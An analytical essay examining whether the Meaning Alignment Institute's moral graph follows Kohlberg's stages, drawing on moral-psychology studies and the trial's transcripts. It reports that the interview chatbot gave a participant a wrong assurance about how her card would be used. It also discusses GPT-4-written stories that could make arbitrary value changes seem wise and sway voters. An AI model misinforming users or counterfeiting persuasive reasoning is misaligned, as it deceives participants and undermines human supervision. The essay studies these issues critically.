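The definitions allow many kinds of upgrade, so the actual upgrades matter more. A move from conventional to postconventional reasoning replaces a group's expectations or laws with principles that someone could use to criticize them. People can easily mistake other changes for that one. A liberal outlook gives more weight to a person's own choices than to tradition or authority, and a child-centered outlook starts with a child's interests instead of an adult's demands. Someone can hold either outlook for the conventional reason that everyone around them does.

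| From | To | Conventional to postconventional? | Liberal or child-centered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspiring Discipline | Igniting Curiosity | No | Yes |
| Religious Adherence | Faith-anchored Personal Growth | Possibly | Yes |
| Following intuition | Engaging with confusion | No | Not especially |
| A bulleted list of viewpoints | Human mentors | No, perhaps the reverse | No |
| A bulleted list of viewpoints | Guided exploration of options | No | Somewhat |
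| Mentors or guided exploration | Thinking critically about the viewpoints | Partly | Yes |

The move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" fits a child-centered view of education much better than it fits Kohlberg's scale. The discipline card lists examples of discipline, role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The curiosity card lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the user toward their passions. Neither card is about what people owe each other, so Kohlberg's scale barely applies to either, though someone might put the discipline card at stage 3 because of the role models.

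It also does not fit Chang's idea of a more comprehensive value. The curiosity card doesn't include discipline as a part or specify when a child needs routine and when they need room to explore. It might still count as clarifying if both values serve a sense of achievement, as the Institute holds, but only the discipline card lists that. A parent who thinks curiosity fades without good habits could reasonably say that the new value omits something, even if the story shown to participants suggests otherwise.

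The move from **religious adherence to personal growth in faith** is the best candidate for a move up Kohlberg's stages. The winning card emphasizes the user's conscience, and stage 6 also defines what is right by a decision of conscience. But stage 6 requires that conscience to follow ethical principles that hold for everyone, and the researchers' description of the winning card includes no such requirement.

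The reasons behind the card could just as well be conventional. Many churches teach their members to seek a personal relationship with God, and someone may value that relationship because their congregation does. Kohlberg would want to know how the person would answer if their conscience and their church disagreed. It is clearer that the upgrade gives the individual more say, so it fits a liberal outlook whatever its stage.

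In the abortion case, participants judged it better to help someone engage with their confusion about a choice than to help them just follow their intuition. This favors reflection over gut feeling, as Kohlberg's theory does, but people can reflect at any stage. A woman might work through her confusion by asking what her parents would think of her, which is stage 3 reasoning, or by asking what rights are involved, which could be stage 5. Preferring reflection isn't especially liberal either, since religious people also pray or seek advice when a first impulse seems unreliable.

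ChatGPT often answered difficult questions with a bulleted list of viewpoints. Edelman and Klingefjord report that participants thought it was better to help users find human mentors or explore the options, and better still to help them think critically about the viewpoints and apply their own critiques.

The step to mentors comes closest to a counterexample among these upgrades. In a comparison of attitudes to abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues link the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" with authority and tradition, and they identify the value behind it as helping the person find people with "more wisdom and life experience". In the step to mentors, participants placed something close to that value above a neutral display of opinions. This does not prove that they moved down Kohlberg's scale, because a bulleted list has no stage, but it is hard to describe as a move toward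 independence from authority.

The next step looks more like a move to a higher stage. Someone who learns to criticize viewpoints can also criticize the expectations of their own group, which postconventional reasoning requires. But people can criticize by any standard. Someone might reject a viewpoint only because acting on it is illegal, which would be a conventional (stage 4) reason.

Of the six upgrades, one might be a move from conventional to postconventional reasoning, and another partly resembles such a move. Four fit a liberal or child-centered outlook at least somewhat. If that pattern held across the whole graph, a critic would have a stronger case that the ranking favors a particular culture than that it reproduces Kohlberg's stages.

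These examples may well be unrepresentative. The Institute chose them from the trial's 100 edges to show what a gain in wisdom looks like, so it was less likely to pick unflattering or puzzling ones. None of the examples is a clear move from independent principle to law, loyalty or duty, but Edelman and Klingefjord released the graph as open data, so someone could search it for such a move. An arrow from a card about following one's conscience to a card about respecting the law would be a clear counterexample. So would one from personal freedom to family duty, provided the reasons on the cards were conventional.

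### No fixed sequence and no top stage

Even if many upgrades pointed toward higher stages, the graph's structure would still differ from that of Kohlberg's theory. A Republican and a Democrat can start from different cards and arrive at the same third one without either having to pass through the other's starting point. An arrow also doesn't show when in life someone should change, or whether most people ever do.

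Kohlberg also worked out where development should lead before he looked at the data. In *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, Kohlberg and Power hold that philosophers have to construct the concept of moral development first, and evidence can then confirm, revise or enrich it. The Institute defines what counts as a step but does not name a final value, so the card that ranks first today could lose its place if a new participant contributed a better one.

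The theory behind the definition also doesn't require a single highest value. Chang argues that whenever reason can resolve a conflict between values, some more comprehensive value resolves it, but she explicitly does not claim that one value resolves all such conflicts. The value that settles a choice between honesty and tact might be irrelevant to a choice between discipline and curiosity.

The end point of Kohlberg's six stages is not fully settled. He considered adding a seventh stage, and other researchers have revised the sixth. In *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, Sonnert and Commons (1994) argue that stage 6 exists only between people, not in any individual. If they are right, no values card could express stage 6, because a card describes what one person pays attention to.

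Finally, each arrow applies only to a particular context. Ranking curiosity above discipline "when motivation is an issue" leaves open whether discipline would be wiser when a child keeps running into the road. In Kohlberg's theory, the order of stages doesn't change with context, so a graph whose order often changed could not be a stage ladder. But the Institute's procedure doesn't guarantee that the order will change. If values that express higher stages ranked higher in every context, the rankings would all follow the same order, and tying them to contexts would make little difference.

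## When people are asked which moral statement is wiser, do they follow the stage order?

The two sets of criteria overlap only in part, so people could apply the Institute's definition without following Kohlberg's stages. Psychologists have tested whether people follow the stages in a task close to comparing moral statements. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) gave people reasons from Kohlberg's scoring manual and asked them to sort these from simplistic to wise. On average, people followed Kohlberg's order at the bottom of the scale but not at the top.

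### Nine reasons for one decision

The participants were 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school pupils. Each read a dilemma and nine short reasons for the same decision. Five of the reasons were typical of stages 1 to 5, and the other four of the half-stages between them. Participants did this three times, with reasons for Heinz not to steal the drug, reasons about a promise, and reasons for Heinz to steal the drug.

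Participants were told to sort the reasons from "simplistic, LEAST SENSIBLE" to "high-minded, MOST SENSIBLE, wise", whether or not they agreed with the decision. The researchers avoided asking which reason was most moral because Dutch students associate "moral" with old-fashioned precepts. This makes the task unusually close to the Institute's question about whether someone became wiser.

People might judge a reason wiser just because it is longer, so the researchers made the reasons within each set roughly equal in length. The three sets averaged 74, 65 and 54 characters. The researchers also scored the complexity of each sentence and found no significant correlation with stage. But with only nine statements in a set, a correlation has to reach about .67 to be significant, so this check could have missed a fairly strong link.

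They then correlated each person's order with Kohlberg's. A correlation of 1 means the two orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Group | People | Average age | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order | Order clear up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 23.4 | .59 | Stage 4 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 20.7 | .53 | Stage 4 |
| Russian pupils, grade 10 | 93 | 16.0 | .42 | Stage 3 |
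| Russian pupils, grade 8 | 103 | 14.0 | .34 | Stage 3 |

The Dutch correlations are substantial, but they leave room for considerable disagreement with Kohlberg's order. For example, a person ranking the reasons from least to most wise might start with the three lowest in Kohlberg's order, then put those for stages 4½ and 5, and then those for stages 2½, 3, 4 and 3½. This ranking has a correlation of .58 with Kohlberg's, about the average for the 1998 students, and matches his on 27 of the 36 possible pairs, even though it places a stage 5 reason below a stage 3 one.

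Boom and colleagues also used a computer to find the order and spacing of the statements that best fitted people's answers. No other order clearly did better than Kohlberg's. The best fit raised the average correlation from .59 to .68 for the 1998 students and from .34 to .58 for the 14-year-olds. These higher figures should be read with caution. In the researchers' made-up example, 50 people rank four stages and many swap stages 3 and 4, but the best fit still gives a correlation of .92, mainly because 47 people put stage 1 first.

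Only 2 of the 749 participants gave identical rankings across the three sets. This counts less against the theory than it seems to, because nine statements can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and swapping two neighbors in one set is enough to prevent a match. The group averages were much steadier, and the two Dutch cohorts produced almost the same pattern.

A moral graph also pools people's judgments, so it could follow the stages closely even if hardly any individual participant did. If 70 percent of people consider the higher-stage card wiser and 15 randomly chosen people vote, a majority will favor that card about 95 percent of the time.

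### Less agreement higher up

The students' average rankings rose clearly up to stage 4, but stage 5 did not rank significantly higher than stage 4. The pupils' rankings leveled off after stage 3. The 14-year-olds sorted the statements above stage 2 more or less at random.

Boom and colleagues had predicted that agreement with the stage order would fade. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they treat Kohlberg's theory as a description of intuitions people already have. They also adopt Piaget's idea that people reach a new stage by noticing the limits of how they used to think. If so, people should see what is wrong with reasons below their own stage but have trouble ordering the reasons above it.

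To test this, the researchers gave most participants a separate questionnaire on moral reasoning. The average correlation between participants' judgments of which statement was wiser and Kohlberg's order was .33 for low scorers, .48 for middle scorers and about .62 for high scorers. People in the higher-scoring groups also agreed about the order further up the stages.

Age and country explain some of this. The low-scoring group was 15 years old on average, so it must have consisted mostly of Russian pupils, who also had less schooling than the Dutch students. But the link also appeared among the 1998 students alone, whose questionnaire scores correlated .42 with how closely they followed Kohlberg's order. Some of that correlation may arise because both measures used the Heinz dilemma.

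The flat top might also mean that the highest stages have no order for people to recognize. To find out, researchers would need plenty of people who reason at stage 5. Boom and colleagues did not expect to find many among undergraduates, and their questionnaire stopped at stage 4, so it could not have identified them.

Even the students' averages had one clear exception to Kohlberg's order. The students ranked the reasons for the half-stage between 4 and 5 lower than that order implies, and the researchers don't explain why. Kohlberg once used the label "stage 4½" for young people who had reasoned at stage 4 and then began to treat right and wrong as matters of personal choice. *An Analysis of Kohlberg’s “Stage 4 ½” within an Enhanced Framework* (Minnameier, 2001) discusses one of them, a 20-year-old who said of Heinz that "a husband's duty is up to the husband to decide". Minnameier thinks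 this is a stage in its own right, and that such people aren't necessarily confused or in transition.

The dispute affects how values cards should be coded. A card about ChatGPT respecting the user's own choice could express this kind of relativism as easily as a stage 5 belief in rights. Coders who counted all such cards as stage 5 would overcount upward edges.

### The top of a moral graph

The suspicion about moral graphs concerns the boundary between conventional and postconventional reasoning (stages 4 and 5), which is where the students stopped agreeing. The stages they agreed about most will hardly appear in a moral graph, because the Institute doesn't count merely instrumental criteria as values. This should exclude avoiding punishment or earning a favor, which are typical concerns at stages 1 and 2.

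A moral graph, however, depends heavily on the judgments near its top. The Institute wants to train models on the winning values, and PageRank ranks cards at the ends of long chains higher. Suppose 15 people judge a transition story between two of the highest cards, and each is equally likely to say yes or no. Under a simple majority rule, the edge will appear half the time, and it will always point in the direction GPT-4 chose for the story. The stricter rule in Edelman and Klingefjord's report would reject most such edges.

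So even if people agree only weakly, the highest values could still end up ranked, in an order that came from chance and from the stories.

### Preferring arguments without understanding them

In 1973, James Rest, who later designed a widely used test of moral reasoning, compared the arguments people understood with the ones they preferred. According to *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Kunka, 1985), people usually understood arguments from the stages below their own and, in most cases, from their own stage. About half also understood arguments at least one stage higher.

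People tended to prefer the highest stage they could understand, as Kohlberg would expect. But some who showed no sign of understanding the higher stages preferred them anyway. This is a problem for any vote about wisdom, because people may choose a statement without understanding why it is supposed to be wiser.

Critics also questioned whether people at higher stages understood more. The psychologist Nicholas Emler pointed out that 4 of the 12 people at stage 4 understood postconventional arguments, compared with 3 of the 6 at stage 5. Thornton and Thornton replied that he had classified people by the stage they used most, and that some also used higher stages. Of the 16 people who reasoned no higher than stage 4, only one understood postconventional arguments.

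Kunka doubts that this settles the matter, because Rest used an early scoring system that placed people at higher stages more readily than Kohlberg's later one. Under the later system, some people who understood postconventional arguments might have counted as stage 4 reasoners.

Rest also asked 47 people to rank statements from all six stages. Boom and colleagues report that he got no clear positive results, and they attribute this to the small sample. That explanation is weak, because an order as strong as the one among the Dutch students should show up in a group of 47. A better explanation may be that Rest's statements came from an older version of the stages.

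Walker, de Vries and Bichard (1984) had people compare statements two at a time, a format closer to the Institute's. According to Boom and colleagues, people valued the higher-stage statements more, even after the researchers controlled for difficult language. The researchers also interviewed participants to find their own stage and had them paraphrase the statements, so the researchers could separate the comparisons people understood from the rest, a check the sorting task lacks. But they scored both the interviews and the paraphrases with Kohlberg's manual, and Boom and colleagues object that this assumes the order the study was meant to test.

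Ratings give more mixed results. In Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT), people read six dilemmas and rate how important 12 statements are for solving each one. *Stage structure in objective moral judgments* (Davison, Robbins and Swanson, 1978) found that the ratings fitted Kohlberg's order, except that some people gave stage 2 reasons more importance than expected.

Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, noticed that the oldest people in the earlier research were seminary students and doctoral students in moral philosophy, who might be unusually alert to moral dilemmas. They repeated the analysis with 234 people, the oldest of whom were mostly graduate students in education, and found no clear stage order.

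Hofmann and colleagues' results were again most irregular near the top. The DIT divides stage 5 into two parts. On the scale they calculated, stages 2, 3 and 4 came out in order, but one part of stage 5 was almost level with stage 4 and the other fell below stage 2. Stage 6 came out highest. Older people scored no higher than younger ones. The researchers thought these results cast more doubt on the DIT than on Kohlberg's theory.

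People also show postconventional thinking more often on the DIT than in Kohlberg's interviews. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues argue in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999) that this is because recognizing an argument is easier than producing one. For example, you might not recall your phone number from ten years ago but still pick it out of a list of five.

The Institute's procedure uses both abilities, since participants describe a value in an interview and then judge values that other people described. Someone could describe a conventional value in the interview and then vote for a postconventional one, so the votes might follow Kohlberg's stage order more closely than the interviews would suggest.

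### Is stage 5 just liberal?

Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) and Emler and Stace (1999) hold that the difference between stages 4 and 5 is political rather than developmental. Stage 4's emphasis on law and order sounds conservative, while stage 5's emphasis on rights that come before the law sounds liberal. Kunka notes that Emler and his fellow critic Robert Hogan largely accept a developmental basis for the first three stages but object to ranking the outlooks of adults.

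Rest and colleagues reject Emler's explanation, but they report that DIT scores typically correlate with political attitudes at between .40 and .65, which means the two share about 16 to 42 percent of their variation.

A correlation can't show which explanation is right, since better reasoning might lead people to liberal conclusions. So Emler, Renwick and Malone had students take the DIT as themselves and then again as someone with different politics. Right-wing students got higher scores when they answered as radicals. If they had scored lower as themselves because they couldn't reason at a higher stage, they should not have been able to raise their scores this way.

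*Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* tested the idea in another political culture, with 75 politically active students and graduates, and its results also supported Emler. But people who can imitate a radical may just know which phrases a radical would like, without understanding the arguments.

Emler and Stace examined what audiences infer about a person's politics from principled and conventional arguments. If readers can tell a person's politics from an argument, they may rank the argument by whether they share those politics.

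Rest and colleagues cite a review of more than 20 studies to reply that DIT scores carry information beyond political attitudes. For example, the scores help predict helpful behavior even after accounting for political attitudes. This is good evidence that the test measures more than politics. But politics could still explain why someone ranks a particular stage 5 statement above a stage 4 one.

Research on logical reasoning gives Emler some support. Kunka reports that people need more advanced logic to reach some of the lower stages, but that researchers had found no substantial evidence of better logic at stage 5 than at stage 4.

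Boom and colleagues argue that politics can't easily explain why people with higher questionnaire scores followed the stage order more closely in the sorting task. They concede that they can't rule out a political explanation for the higher stages. Emler's view could explain why they found no average difference between stages 4 and 5. If liberals ranked stage 5 above stage 4 and conservatives did the reverse, the two rankings would cancel out in the average.

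People's rankings of the higher-stage statements did not cluster around a single position. A political split could explain this, as could a mix of people who understood the statements and people who didn't. The published results include no information about participants' politics, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The Institute's trial could be a better test of Emler's political explanation, because it recruited participants by political affiliation. If Emler is right, Democrats should accept stories that move from law or duty to individual rights more often than Republicans do. If both groups accept them equally often, politics is a less likely explanation.

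### Or does it only sound wiser?

People might also choose the statement that sounds more educated, even when the statements are matched for length. In the set about a promise, the three lowest reasons dealt with reward and punishment, while the highest dealt with human dignity and autonomy, which sounds more high-minded. Boom and colleagues checked whether such differences in content affected the results across the three sets and found no systematic effect.

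They also point out that verbal intelligence is only modestly related to moral reasoning. The correlation was at most .30 in a large ordinary sample, and the highest they know of is .49. These figures suggest that moral reasoning tests are not just vocabulary tests, but they are weaker evidence about the sorting task, where even people with average verbal skills could be impressed by elegant wording.

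Education may affect which arguments people take in. Narvaez and Gleason had people read moral stories and essays and then tested what they remembered. Undergraduates were best at recalling the lower-stage arguments, while graduate students in political science and philosophy were best at recalling the higher-stage ones. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and moral judgment scores, so familiarity with this kind of argument probably has its own effect on recall.

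A good check would be to add statements that sound impressive but mean very little. The DIT includes some for this purpose, but the sorting task had none. If people ranked the empty statements as high as the stage 5 ones, their rankings would be poor evidence that they recognize better reasoning.

### From reasons to values cards

The sorting task probably made stage differences easier to see than a moral graph does. All nine reasons in a set supported the same decision and nearly all concerned the same norm, such as keeping a promise, so stage was one of the few differences between them. Values cards differ in many other ways. Someone comparing "Inspiring Discipline" with "Igniting Curiosity" may never think about anything Kohlberg measured. This alone should make votes on cards follow the stages less closely than the Dutch students' sorting did.

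In the sorting task, people also judged justifications, which a values card can leave out. Two voters could prefer the same card for reasons from different stages, and the edge would record only that they agreed.

The stories could have the opposite effect. In the sorting task, people saw nine statements without stories and could put them in any order. The Institute's participants read about someone who had moved from one value to the other and was glad of it. A story like this is most likely to sway people who have no firm view of their own, and the Dutch students had the least firm views about the highest stages.

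## How much of the order comes from the language model?

Participants in the Institute's trial read an argument that GPT-4 had written for one side, whereas the Dutch students sorted statements that nobody had argued for. GPT-4 had also interviewed the participants and written their cards, and a language model had merged similar cards and chosen which ones to compare. If the edges point toward higher stages, they could reflect the model's idea of moral progress as much as the public's.

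These tasks would affect the edges in different ways. If the model rewrote everyone's values in the language of principles, the whole graph would sit high on Kohlberg's scale, but fewer edges would join cards at different stages, so the ladder would be harder to see. The choice of pairs and the stories, however, could make the edges point upward.

### Before the vote

The interview starts to filter moral outlooks when someone answers with a rule, because the chatbot can then ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable. Someone at stage 4 may answer that the law protects everyone from chaos. But someone who thinks a command binds because God gave it has no further good to offer. Edelman and Klingefjord acknowledge in a footnote that not every rule has an underlying value. When there is none, they write, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. The conviction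 itself therefore has little chance of becoming a card.

The chatbot treats ugly motives similarly. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* gives the example of someone whose stated value is "making the suckers pay". The chatbot looks for a more relatable motive that the person will accept, such as "taking agency over my situation". A coder could fairly easily put the first phrase at stage 2, but the second sounds much more principled and could belong to almost any stage.

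The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* describes a double-check that the interview process isn't "incepting values in people's minds" (planting them there) or settling for a value that just sounds good. But the check relies on the software to detect its own influence.

When the model writes a card, it chooses the words that later participants will judge. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* counts this as an advantage because the model's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. But wording that everyone can accept tends to leave out what only some people accept, such as the authority of a particular church, and conventional reasoning often rests on such beliefs. Klingefjord and colleagues add that they can tune how specific the cards are, so how much they leave out is partly a design choice.

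Merging can remove distinctions too. Two cards count as the same value only if their authors would agree that any difference between them was an oversight, and the model has to predict this before either author is asked. Suppose one card is about keeping promises because your friends rely on you, and another is about keeping them because promises hold society together. If the model treats the difference as an oversight, it merges a stage 3 card with a stage 4 card, and no edge can join them.

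The model could produce a ladder more directly through the choice of pairs. In the Institute's original plan, participants would compare two values only if the Institute's software found that one might be more comprehensive than the other. A model trained on many arguments for putting rights before law, and few for the reverse, might mostly propose moves from law to rights. Participants can reject a proposed move but can't propose their own.

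### How GPT-4 wrote the curiosity story

Klingefjord and colleagues publish the intermediate steps behind one transition story, about moving from discipline to curiosity. Before writing the story, GPT-4 answers a series of questions in the voice of someone who has already made the move.

| Question | GPT-4's answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| What were both values really about? | Achievement and personal growth |
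| What was clarified about the first value? | Curiosity can drive both more powerfully than discipline alone |
| How did "examples of discipline" change? | Curious people can be inspiring examples too |
| How did "strategies for instilling discipline" change? | Guiding people toward their passions takes their place |
| How did the "sense of achievement" change? | Achievement through curiosity can be even more fulfilling |

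Every question presupposes that the new value improves on the old one, and none covers whether the two values serve the same end, what the old one did better, or when someone might need it again.

The standard of comparison also shifts. The discipline card lists a sense of achievement. GPT-4 added personal growth, which neither card mentions, and then described curiosity as better at producing both. In the finished story, the narrator also finds curiosity more enjoyable and easier to sustain, although the discipline card doesn't list enjoyment.

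A qualification in the working is missing from the story that participants read. In the working, curiosity beats discipline "alone", which leaves open that a child might need some of each. In the story, the narrator was so absorbed in astronomy that there was "no need for discipline or force". That is very close to the Institute's definition of a wiser value, which is that you no longer need the old one, so the story gives participants the conclusion that their votes should establish.

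It has also drifted from the parent's question about homework. The narrator researches a favorite subject for hours, unprompted. That is poor evidence about a boy who won't do his homework and may already be following his curiosity at the computer.

The same questions would work just as well for the opposite move. The narrator might have started a new hobby every month and finished none, then watched a friend practice the piano every morning. She decides that both values were really about achievement, and that a routine kept her going through the dull stretches when curiosity didn't. Many parents would find this at least as convincing as the astronomy story.

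The chain could make almost any move look like progress, including one from conscience to law, so it has no obvious bias toward Kohlberg's higher stages. Any such bias would have to come mainly from which moves the model wrote stories about, and the stories would then help those moves win votes.

The Institute can reasonably respond that people can't assess a claimed gain in wisdom without hearing the case for it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberative democracy, where people learn from each other before they decide, and 70.3 percent of their participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But in a real deliberation, unlike in the stories, someone can argue for discipline.

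Edelman and Klingefjord raise the underlying problem when they imagine a superintelligent AI adding new values to the graph. They write that for people to supervise the AI, its moral reasoning would have to be "hard to counterfeit", meaning that it couldn't make arbitrary moves sound good. An outline of the Institute's Wise AI project lists as a research problem whether moral reasoning is easier to check than to generate. The piano story suggests that even a model as old as GPT-4 might be able to counterfeit moral reasoning about everyday values, but only a test with participants could show that.

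The paper prints the prompts for two side analyses and refers readers to the project's public code for those used in the interviews and stories. The prompt that groups the cards is probably the most revealing, since it determines which moves get a story.

### What the Christian participant said

Klingefjord and colleagues also print the whole interview behind the "Religious Adherence" card. They chose it because a language model had rated the participant's opening reply the most ideological of those about abortion, so it shows how the procedure handles a difficult case.

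She wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion. She said that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that God's commandment against killing makes no exception for babies. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she said that she now thinks about how others would feel, not just about herself. She also said that when she once thought she was pregnant, she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions.

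The user's opening reply focused on a life that an abortion would end, but the card is about her relationship with her own beliefs and mentions neither the baby nor other people's feelings.

Much of the card's wording came from GPT-4. In its first reply, the chatbot described her as "aligning actions" with religious teachings. Later it asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values. She agreed in nearly the same words, and the card lists actions that "align" with the user's beliefs. She never mentioned loyalty or blessing, but the card lists feelings of both. She had talked about the outcome of her actions, but the card lists the consequences of not adhering to a religion.

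Anyone who assigned a stage to this card would therefore be scoring GPT-4 as well as her, so coders would need the transcripts. The feelings of loyalty suggest stage 3, but the card omits a stage 3 concern that she did express, about how others would feel. Her belief that life is sacred could belong to stage 4 or higher, depending on how she defended it, and the card omits that too.

The dispute about other faiths came at the end. When she limited the card to Christians, the chatbot told her the card was specific to her values and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. She still refused, because she could not encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot then asked whether the card was accurate for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting the value before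 anyone had dealt with that condition.

The chatbot's assurance was wrong. The Institute was collecting cards for one model that would serve everyone, and her card went into the shared graph with no restriction to Christians. Her agreement was conditional, but the card did not include the condition.

The Institute could not reasonably have adopted her condition, since a public model that supported only Christians in their faith would fail everyone else, but it could have recorded her objection. A later survey found no link between how ideological participants' first replies were and how well they felt their values expressed what they cared about. This is reassuring about the average participant, but someone can recognize a value as their own and still not notice what the card left out.

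### How models reason about moral dilemmas

One interview can't show whether models favor a particular style of moral reasoning. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six dilemmas, including Heinz's, to 13 language models and sorted more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
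| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Even the smallest model averaged 5.17, and the averages for all 13 models ranged from 5.00 to 6.00. Answers given as a moral philosopher averaged 5.61 and answers to a plain question averaged 5.20, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap between models and people is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. Other language models assigned the stages, and they will have scored the answers too high if they give too much credit for mentioning dignity and rights. The human figures are also odd, because Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6.

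Kasat and colleagues suspect that training explains the pattern. Developers reward models for answers that raters find ethical, and answers about human rights and universal principles do well, so models learn to talk that way about any dilemma. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism". They point to models that gave stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices more typical of stage 3 or 4, but this is weak evidence, since people at different stages can make the same choice. Whether a model understands the principles it cites hardly matters for a moral graph, though, because participants read the model's words either way.

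The Defining Issues Test gives different results. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) applied it to language models. Scores run from 0 to 100. Low scores tend to go with self-interest, middle scores with social conventions, and high scores with universal rights and principles. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) cites a score of 55.68 for GPT-4 in English. DeepSeek-R1, a newer Chinese model, scored 35, which the paper places between self-preservation and social convention.

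DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 13 models in Kasat and colleagues' study, all of which gave mostly stage 5 and 6 answers. People, by contrast, usually look more postconventional on the test than in an interview. DeepSeek-R1 may be better at writing in a principled style than at picking out principled considerations, or the judges may have scored its answers too generously.

The Institute's procedure uses both abilities. Writing cards and stories depends on style, where the models look strongly postconventional. Choosing which of two values might be wiser is closer to the Defining Issues Test, where GPT-4 scored nearer the middle of the scale than the top. So these studies give good reason to expect a postconventional tone in the cards and stories, but less reason to expect that the model would keep proposing moves up Kohlberg's stages, which a ladder would require.

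### An American accent

A model could also favor a culture instead of a stage. In an exploratory 2022 study, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-3 summarize texts in several languages about contested values, and its summaries kept showing an American perspective. GPT-3 is long out of date, and summarizing a text is a different task from interviewing a person. But both involve restating what someone else believes, and a lot can change in the process, as the Christian participant's card shows.

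Newer models' scores also vary with language. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's score on the Defining Issues Test fell from 35 to 29, and GPT-4's fell from 55.68 to 49.44. The test's translation may explain part of the drop. Still, if a model's weighting of moral considerations changes with the language, the language of the interview could affect which values appear on the cards.

Models may also be too consistent. In Kasat and colleagues' study, the models' average scores on six dilemmas ranged from 5.28, for a dilemma about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem, where someone can sacrifice one person to save several. The Institute relies on moral contexts to keep its graph from becoming a single ranking. If one model writes the stories for every context in the same moral tone, the rankings for different contexts could be more alike than people's own views would be.

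In the 2023 trial, an American slant would have been hard to notice because all the participants were American. The upgrade from discipline to curiosity might have seemed like common sense to them.

### Can a story change the vote?

Kasat and colleagues cite an experiment by Garcia and colleagues (2024) in which people preferred moral judgments written by language models and were only modestly better than chance at telling which ones a model had written. People can prefer a judgment without changing their minds because of it, but the Institute's trial didn't require participants to change their minds. They only had to find a short story plausible enough to answer "yes".

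A small effect would matter. Suppose 45 percent of people would consider a move wise without the story, and one in five of the others change their minds after reading it. Then 56 percent say yes. With 15 randomly chosen voters and a simple majority rule, the chance of an edge rises from about 35 percent to about 68 percent.

Voters in the trial rarely disagreed about the direction of an edge. You would expect this if the model had picked real improvements, but also if its stories were convincing whatever it picked. Participants did not accept everything, since they ranked neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other. The overall share of "yes" answers would help distinguish the two explanations, but neither account of the trial includes it.

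The best evidence for the Institute comes from a question it asked afterward. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own card beside two neighbors, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. When asked, 89 percent said their card was in a fair position. As the paper describes it, this question came without a story, so the order can't depend entirely on GPT-4's storytelling. But participants were judging a result that other people had already voted for, which makes it easier to agree.

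Klingefjord and colleagues admit that model bias could affect their method, and that more work is needed on how much a convincing story can sway participants. They hope to replace GPT-4's stories with real ones from users' conversations.

The Christian participant had already told such a story. She would once have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself, but she later came to think of others and look to the Bible for guidance. In Kohlberg's terms this is probably a step up, from self-interest to conventional reasoning, but it is also a move away from her earlier pro-choice view. A graph built from stories like hers could follow the lower part of Kohlberg's order and still be less liberal than the examples the Institute has published.

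Real stories would also be biased, because people rarely volunteer stories about becoming less wise. A model would still conduct the interviews, write the cards and choose the pairs. But real people move in both directions between discipline and curiosity, and a collection of their stories would show how many went each way.

Neither account of the trial reports a comparison with human-written stories, or with stories that run in the opposite direction. Without such comparisons, it is unknown how many of the 100 edges depended on GPT-4 writing the stories.

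## Are less educated participants disadvantaged?

GPT-4's style may suit some participants better than others. School and college give people practice at stating general reasons for what they do, and a values card states such a reason. Someone with little schooling could be at a disadvantage. The chatbot might rewrite their value in words they would never use, or their card might lose comparisons because it is concrete or sounds like a rule. Their votes might also be less consistent, which would give them less say over the arrows.

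Each possibility needs its own evidence. A participant could be delighted with their card and still see it lose every comparison.

### A value in someone else's words

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't used to describing their values as lists of what they attend to. People usually talk about goals, norms, rules or slogans, so the chatbot has to translate for nearly everyone. Whether this disadvantages less educated participants depends partly on whose way of speaking it translates into.

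The paper shows how specific cards can be with three that "honesty" might turn into. "Epistemic Humility" includes the purpose someone feels when they refine their beliefs "in light of counter-evidence". "Honest Exchange" is about choosing precise phrasings and inviting the other person's view. "Embodied Authenticity" lists bodily sensations of openness or constriction. The first card sounds academic, and the last sounds like something said in therapy. Someone who says "I don't lie, and if I give you my word I keep it" also has a clear idea of honesty, but none of these cards expresses it.

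A person's view can keep its meaning when it is put in a different register. A good lawyer, for example, can restate a client's complaint exactly in terms the client would never use. Restatement does harm when it changes the meaning and the person doesn't notice, or notices but doesn't object.

The Institute relies on participants to object, and schooling may affect who does. *Education Moderates Some Response Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Narayan and Krosnick, 1996) reanalyzed a large set of survey-wording experiments and found that people with less schooling were more likely to agree with a statement whatever it said. A less educated participant's approval of a card is therefore weaker evidence.

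Still, the approval figures are high enough to rule out widespread dissatisfaction among less educated participants. If all 500 participants answered, the 5 percent who did not feel well represented by their merged card were about 25 people. Even if all 25 belonged to a group of 200 participants who had never been to college, seven-eighths of that group would have felt well represented.

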